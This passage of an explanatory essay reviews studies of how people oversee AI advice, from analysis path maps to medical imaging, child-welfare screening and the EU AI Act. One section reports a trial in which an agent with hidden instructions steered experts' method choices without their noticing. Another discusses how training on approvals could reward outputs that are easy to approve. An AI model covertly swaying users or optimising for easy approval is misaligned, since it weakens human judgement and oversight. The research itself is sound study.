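The researchers recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but not enough to construct a set of alternative analyses themselves. Each participant considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chances of winning a fight. Experts had previously defined several defensible analyses of each dataset, with results that ranged from positive to negative. Participants stated what they believed, saw results from analyses they thought an AI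 agent had chosen, and stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, with either the lowest or the highest result. For the other they saw either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest) or all nine.

| | Effect of several analyses compared with one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the extreme result | −0.63 | −0.99 to −0.24 |
| Distance of final belief from the middle result | −0.38 | −0.76 to 0.00 |
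| Width of the range people thought plausible | 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.39 |
| Review time | 0.96 | 0.68 to 1.25 |
| Load from the task's complexity | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Load from the display's complexity | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.67 |
| Productive mental effort | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.50 |

These effects are standardised. In ordinary units, Weight of Advice (0 for ignoring a figure, 1 for adopting it) fell by 0.28, and people spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing.

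The experiment shows that people can anchor on one defensible result, but it probably exaggerates how much harm that does. An agent that picked one of the nine analyses at random would pick the lowest or highest only two times in nine. The measure also favours the map because, when participants saw several results, the researchers calculated the weight on whichever extreme the person had moved towards, so anyone who settled on the middle result would score low. They also removed some outlying scores, a step that was not in their preregistered plan.

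More worryingly, the range of answers participants considered plausible hardly widened after they saw that reasonable analyses could disagree about whether an effect was positive or negative. Some said they had looked for a single "correct" analysis, and one participant chose the analysis that best matched their own beliefs.

Increasing the number of paths from three to nine seemed to lower the weight on the extreme a little further (−0.20), but the interval ran from −0.74 to 0.34. Three paths may be enough, as the researchers suggest, but the study was too small to settle this.

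When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, such as another variable or statistical model. Ten others mentioned changing the variables or the model without saying how. This is a problem for logs and decision cards, which, unlike a map, leave readers to think of alternatives themselves. An entry such as "Assumed: three years" helps only readers who think to consider another period, such as five years.

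The experiment did not test whether maps help people find the output that is valid for them, because participants had no private information, like the officer's phone call, that made one analysis more suitable than another. Experts also drew up the alternatives. An agent that drew up its own alternatives might leave out the one that mattered, and it can't try out an alternative purchase without buying something.

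### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts should be better than novices at thinking of alternatives. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of whether experts maintain their own judgement when working with an agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, a realistic job to do with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They had to help a fictional farming cooperative decide whether to expand or discontinue an advice programme for its members. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

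The analysts had to make four choices of method before making a recommendation, each between two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists some of these choices in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms inside and outside the programme after adjusting for other differences, or compare how the two groups had changed over time.

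A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. Participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side but stay honest. According to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was also instructed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

| | Effect of the agent's leaning (percentage points) | p |
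|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four questions of method | +72 | < .001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 | < .001 |
| Making the recommendation the agent favoured | +17 | .069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | .110 |

On the questions of method, analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. IT之家 reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

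The recommendation the agent leaned toward had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance (the p-value implies a range from about −1 to 35 percentage points). But the agent's four leanings on method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but a plausible explanation is that the choice of method affects the estimate, and whether the estimate is above or below the board's threshold largely determines the recommendation. Similarly, if a bank lets an agent prepare the report and reserves the final decision for a person, that person may have little left to decide, since an officer who accepts a three-year period, for example, is led to a refusal.

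Most participants could recall their choices accurately afterwards, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent. These figures don't quite support KIberblick's headline that the experts followed the agent without noticing, because someone who justifies measuring yield per hectare will normally give reasons for the measure, not say who suggested it. The paper leaves open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

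KIberblick reports that the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before any data arrive prevents researchers from choosing their measures to suit the results. The late registration is a flaw, but it seems unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points. The smaller effects, which would have been easier to produce this way, were not statistically significant.

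### Is it a fault to follow a defensible suggestion?

By the usual definition, these analysts did not over-rely on the agent, because neither option was wrong. They followed an honest argument for a reasonable method, as people follow a colleague's advice. Without an agent, an analyst might have chosen a method out of habit, which is hardly a better reason.

The agent may also have improved their work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses by people working without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The coin flips determined only which options the agent favoured, not who used it, so differences between the two groups of people could explain some of the gap. Even if the agent accounted for only half of the gap, few employers would want to remove it.

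The argument against following the agent is that the discussion was one-sided. If both options had good arguments behind them, an analyst who weighed both would sometimes have disagreed with the agent. Instead, the analyst usually chose whichever option the agent argued for. The cooperative's board would believe it was paying for an expert's judgement on how to measure productivity, when a coin flip had largely determined the choice.

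The harm grows when many people use the same agent. Suppose ten teams independently choose between two equally popular methods. The chance that all ten choose the same one is about 1 in 500. If all ten use an agent that leans toward one method, and each team chooses that method 86% of the time, the chance that they all choose it is 22%. A reader who saw ten teams agree would take this as strong support for the method. Reviewing the reports one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each team's choice might be defensible.

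According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest arguments on both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The trial tested neither remedy, but its results give some reason to doubt that asking first would be enough, because participants who had already taken a side were still much more likely to abandon it when the agent disagreed. Presenting both sides is closer to the maps of alternative paths, which did change what novices concluded. Neither remedy would show the board where the choices came from, so a report should also list the assumptions the agent proposed and show how the result changes without them.

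### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Anthropic presents the trial as a question about whether experts really make the important decisions when they work with agents. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can take steps that nobody planned for, so people have to supervise them as they work. But users are also trying to get their own task done, and the agent produces more than they can follow. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and situational awareness they would need to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as it takes over more of the work.

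Mitchell and colleagues add the risk of a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' reactions. If a tired reviewer approves a confident summary without checking it, the approval counts as a success. Training then favours outputs that are easy to approve, which makes the next reviewer even less likely to check. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the paper does not show it happening in a deployed agent.

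The trial supports part of this argument. Experts let an agent make most of their choices of method, and their experience did not reliably protect them. But each participant used the agent for only about an hour, so the trial can't show that their judgement got worse over time. For evidence of such a decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of people losing skills when using other kinds of automation, on users' own reports, and on early evidence from people writing essays with language models.

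Results are also more favourable to agents on tasks with right answers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts decide which reported emails are attempts at fraud. Analysts with the agent gave verdicts 77% more accurate than the control group's. They also found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, partly because the agent sorted the queue. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the analysts may have improved simply by accepting more verdicts from an accurate agent. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that working with agents generally makes people's decisions worse.

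Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but reply that an interface can't cure fatigue or restore lost skill. The studies of Atlas and of path maps suggest that design can help more than they imply, since rearranging or adding results changed what people noticed and believed within a single session. But Sidecar and the path maps also increased mental effort, and a reviewer with sixty reports may not keep that up. Atlas reduced the reported workload, perhaps because it organised material that participants had to go through anyway.

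Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals concern the organisation rather than the interface. They want employers to schedule breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and separate the role of reviewer from the role of anyone who gains from an approval. They also suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. They warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance of their staff.

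A bank could also use canaries to test the claim that oversight degrades the overseer. Half of its officers would review agents' reports all week, and the other half would spend one day a week preparing reports themselves. The bank would plant a few errors each month, such as monthly takings entered as yearly ones, and, before any decision went out, correct those the officers missed. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the officers who only review should catch fewer errors over time, and the gap between the two groups should widen.

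## Explanation interfaces in medicine, welfare and other professional work

The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of administrative records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time after the tool's launch in August 2016, a software fault caused some of those records to reach the model as zeros, so hotline workers saw wrong scores. It would be hard to justify planting such errors deliberately when a child's safety depends on the result. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

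Such evidence is rare. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that most research on human-AI interaction consists of isolated trials in laboratories or with crowd workers, which leave out organisational pressure, time limits and scarce resources. The hotline workers faced all of these, and they also had training, colleagues nearby and information that the model never received.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

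A call screener takes a report from someone such as a teacher or relative, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. If the model scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the report must be investigated unless a supervisor approves an exception.

The workers did use the tool. Among families whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the share for all families stayed at about 45%. But they also seemed to notice many of the wrong scores:

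| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 that was right or too high | about 30% |
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Any "mandatory screen-in" | 66% |
| A "mandatory screen-in" caused by a wrong score | 57% |

Workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated high-risk families about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct. When the fault wrongly made an investigation mandatory, they still investigated more than half the time. Overruling the tool in those cases required a supervisor's approval, and leaving a child in danger is a frightening mistake, so caution could explain part of the difference.

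Later outcomes suggest that the workers' suspicions were often sound. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. As with refused loans, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they didn't investigate. The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate, so a worker who agreed with it could still have been wrong.

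The fault had corrupted the model's inputs but not the records on the workers' own screens. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' access to those records was important, as was their experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired after the launch might be less able to decide without the score. Access to the records would also help less if the model's inputs were correct but its training had produced a wrong rule, because the inputs would then match the records.

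The tool displayed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the zeros, but might also have led workers to think they didn't need to open the originals.

### What the screeners knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the same hotline to find out how workers made these decisions. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They also watched most of them work and listened to screeners take 32 calls.

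In one case, the score was high, apparently because the records included a child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and nothing else suggested immediate danger, so the workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative visiting the family. The model had no information about the visit, and the workers chose to investigate.

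Workers also considered why someone was calling. Repeated reports about a family can raise its score, but separated parents sometimes report each other during a dispute. The tool counts these reports, but a screener who has spoken to the people involved can ask what caused them. The workers built an account of the family and tested the score against it, much as data/frame theory describes.

The workers' account could be wrong, however. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who saw no connection between a prison term ten years ago and "what's going on today". This objection is reasonable, and the researchers credit workers with reducing the tool's racial disparities. But an old conviction might still predict harm on average, even if it seems irrelevant to a particular family. Kawakami and colleagues recorded why workers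 overrode the score but did not record whether the children turned out to be safe.

An override also does not necessarily mean that the model made a mistake. The tool estimates the chance of later events such as a child's removal from home, while workers put great weight on whether the child is safe now. A family can be at high risk of such events without needing an investigation today. Explaining the score would not settle this disagreement, because the score does not measure the child's current safety.

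Most of the workers knew little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. The county publishes documents about the model online but deliberately told its staff little, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers taught themselves by making a game of guessing the score before it appeared and by discussing surprising scores with colleagues, although the official procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to each case. One screener wanted to remove a factor and see the new score, which is the "what if" control that the loan officer would use to correct the takings.

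Laboratory studies usually test people alone, so they miss the help colleagues give one another and the pressure employers apply. Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures affected how much workers relied on the score, whether or not they trusted it.

Cheng and Chouldechova, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior hotline workers were far more likely than others to recommend an investigation, even at the same score. That could reflect better judgement or greater caution. Either way, the difference makes it harder to achieve one of Allegheny County DHS's (2024) aims for the tool, which is to make screeners use data more consistently while leaving them free to disagree with it.

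### Radiologists and results without reasons

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to look for breast cancer or lung cancer, or to estimate children's bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologist less certain.

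Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They put effort into relating the results to what they had seen themselves, which the researchers call "AI interrogation practices". Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results did not become part of their decisions. The researchers observed how people worked, so their findings can't show which department made better diagnoses.

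The hotline workers could check a score against the family's records or by asking the caller. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but if the AI reports a tumour without marking its location, the radiologist has no specific area to check. A hospital may therefore pay for a tool whose results its radiologists look at and then disregard.

### A biased model for patients who cannot breathe

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether pointing to a place on a chest X-ray helps clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.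 The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, and a ninth with the opinion of a fictional colleague. In three of the six AI cases, the model was an ordinary one that made some mistakes. In the other three, the researchers had given it a systematic bias, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Of the participants, 226 also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas behind each prediction, and 231 saw only the predictions. A biased model's heatmap could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bone, which a clinician might have recognised as a warning.

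| AI output | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 |
| Biased model, heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but this gain could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

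These clinicians had medical training, and the case file contained other evidence about the patient. But they lacked a reason to distrust the prediction, and a highlighted patch of bone apparently didn't give them one. Someone who sees the diagnosis and the heatmap together may look for a way to make them fit, like the radiologist in Kaur and colleagues' imagined case.

Whether such a tool does harm overall depends on how often the bias affects a case. If the results with heatmaps held in a hospital, the 4.4-point gain on ordinary cases would cancel the 9.1-point loss on biased ones when about a third of cases were biased (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 33%). Below that share, clinicians would be more accurate on average with the tool. But a bias concentrates errors on particular people. If it affected only patients over 80, average accuracy could improve while those patients got worse care.

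The experiment left out much of hospital work. Participants could not examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether a treatment worked, and any of these might have exposed a wrong diagnosis. They also worked without interruptions and had not formed the habits that people develop after months with the same tool.

### Brain scans and the cost of rejecting good advice

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* that rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice, which Jabbour and colleagues worried clinicians would do. Their 125 participants looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan.

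Yesil's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), an October account of the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, adds that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. When the AI was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. Part of this improvement comes from seeing a correct answer, but the annotations also reduced underreliance and helped most with difficult scans that contained a bleed.

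It is less clear that underreliance is the worse habit, because readers saw 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, which gave them four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A reader who rejected 10% of the right predictions would make four errors, while one who accepted 30% of the wrong predictions would make three, even though the second reader's error rate is three times as high. The finding still matters to a hospital whose AI is usually right, because a warning that only makes doctors more sceptical could lead to more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

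*Calibrating Reliance* reports the same pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, from knee scans to heart traces. AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and participants rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. However, they all answered before seeing the AI's advice, which may have made them more inclined to defend their first answer.

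Other visual explanations have helped little beyond the prediction itself. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

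In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on example images did not clearly reduce the error further, and some sonographers did worse with them. An average can hide such differences, so a hospital should also check results for individual clinicians.

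The brain-scan annotations may have worked better because they were easier to check. A mark on a suspected bleed shows the radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can then check whether blood is visible there. A heatmap is a less useful clue because it shows only which areas influenced the model. This explanation is conjecture, since no experiment compared the two on the same scans. Annotations are also limited because the AI leaves no mark to examine when it misses a bleed.

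Checking also takes time. Yesil reports that correct annotated advice saved less than two seconds per scan, a difference that could be due to chance. Del Gaizo (2026) concludes that in routine remote radiology, interpretability matters, but so do few false alarms and fast results. Even a clear mark doesn't help if it arrives after the radiologist has finished the report.

### Do experts resist a persuasive explanation?

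*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared laypeople with doctors. The 623 laypeople each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model.

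| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points. Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would happen if they simply made people agree with the AI more often. At these rates, people would be more accurate overall with written explanations than with the prediction alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because missing a melanoma is far worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

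The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. The AI's suggestions raised that figure by about 21 percentage points, while wrong suggestions barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were protected from the AI's mistakes by their expertise.

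That conclusion is doubtful, because a doctor who is right only 11.5% of the time alone can hardly do worse when the AI is wrong. The paper's measure of deference has a similar problem, because it counts people as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. A doctor with 11.5% accuracy who never looked at the AI would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and would then count as deferring to it. Medical students counted as deferential more often than doctors on the same task, but if they knew less, they would also get more of those cases wrong without the AI.

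HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a trade report on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August, says that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, their accuracy improved about eight points less with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant (p = .268).

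Xu and colleagues also recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between those who answered first and those who saw the AI's answer first, either among laypeople (p = .650) or doctors (p = .572). They base the recommendation mainly on having classified more people as deferential when the AI came first, and that increase was not significant among laypeople.

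Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found more encouraging results with specialists. In their study, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases, using a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

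The researchers' own figures give little support to their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. When the researchers kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The gain over the plain diagnosis may therefore have come partly from better answers and partly from radiologists accepting more of the right ones.

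The list of five diagnoses did worst at preventing errors. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking about what it leaves out. Designs that show evidence for several options may carry the same risk, although this list also ranked its options and labelled one as the best fit. GPT-4 was also wrong about more cases in this format, and those extra errors may have been harder to notice.

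### What the law asks of the screen

Legislators in the EU and the US have written assumptions about human review into law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness and much of the AI in medical devices as high-risk. The original text set the high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

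Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The article does not prescribe any kind of explanation, which is sensible given how little heatmaps helped. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment might have gained more from a one-sentence warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, because they would have known which predictions to doubt. The experiment did not test such a warning.

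Article 14 deals with human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system

The power to override is the easiest of these to provide. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could have ignored every prediction, but the biased model still made them less accurate. Knowing that a system can fail is not enough either, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment knew this about their aid and still followed many of its wrong instructions. The Allegheny workers came closer to what the article calls for, and they had the original records as well as the right to disagree. The article also warns about relying too much on a system but not about rejecting good advice,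 which was the more common failure in the brain-scan study.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers credit scoring, but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. If the baker lived in the EU, the bank would have to be able to tell her what part the 31% estimate played in its refusal.

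The officer may not be able to answer that reliably from memory. In Anthropic's trial, few analysts mentioned the agent when they justified choices it had influenced. A bank would do better to record what the screen showed, what the officer opened and whether the officer changed anything. Even a complete record can't show how much the estimate influenced an officer who would have refused anyway.

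The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. The FDA issued guidance in September 2022 on how it interprets this condition, and revised the guidance in January 2026.

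The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the tools that read X-rays and brain scans in these experiments could not qualify, however good their explanations were. The exemption is more relevant to a program that recommends a drug from a patient's written records. Under the guidance, developers of such programs should describe the underlying data and method in terms a clinician can understand, and point out missing information about the patient.

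This test concerns whether a clinician could review the basis for a recommendation, while experiments measure whether people do review it and catch the errors. Readers in Irons and colleagues' study caught about twice as many wrong answers when they were given passages from the source as when they were given an AI's written explanation. A developer could offer either one as the basis, so the choice between them may matter more to patients than whether the software has an explanation.

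Time also limits what people can review. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that clinicians facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions falls outside the exemption. The checking model leads to the same conclusion, because a minute's delay can matter far more when a patient is struggling to breathe than in a quiet office.
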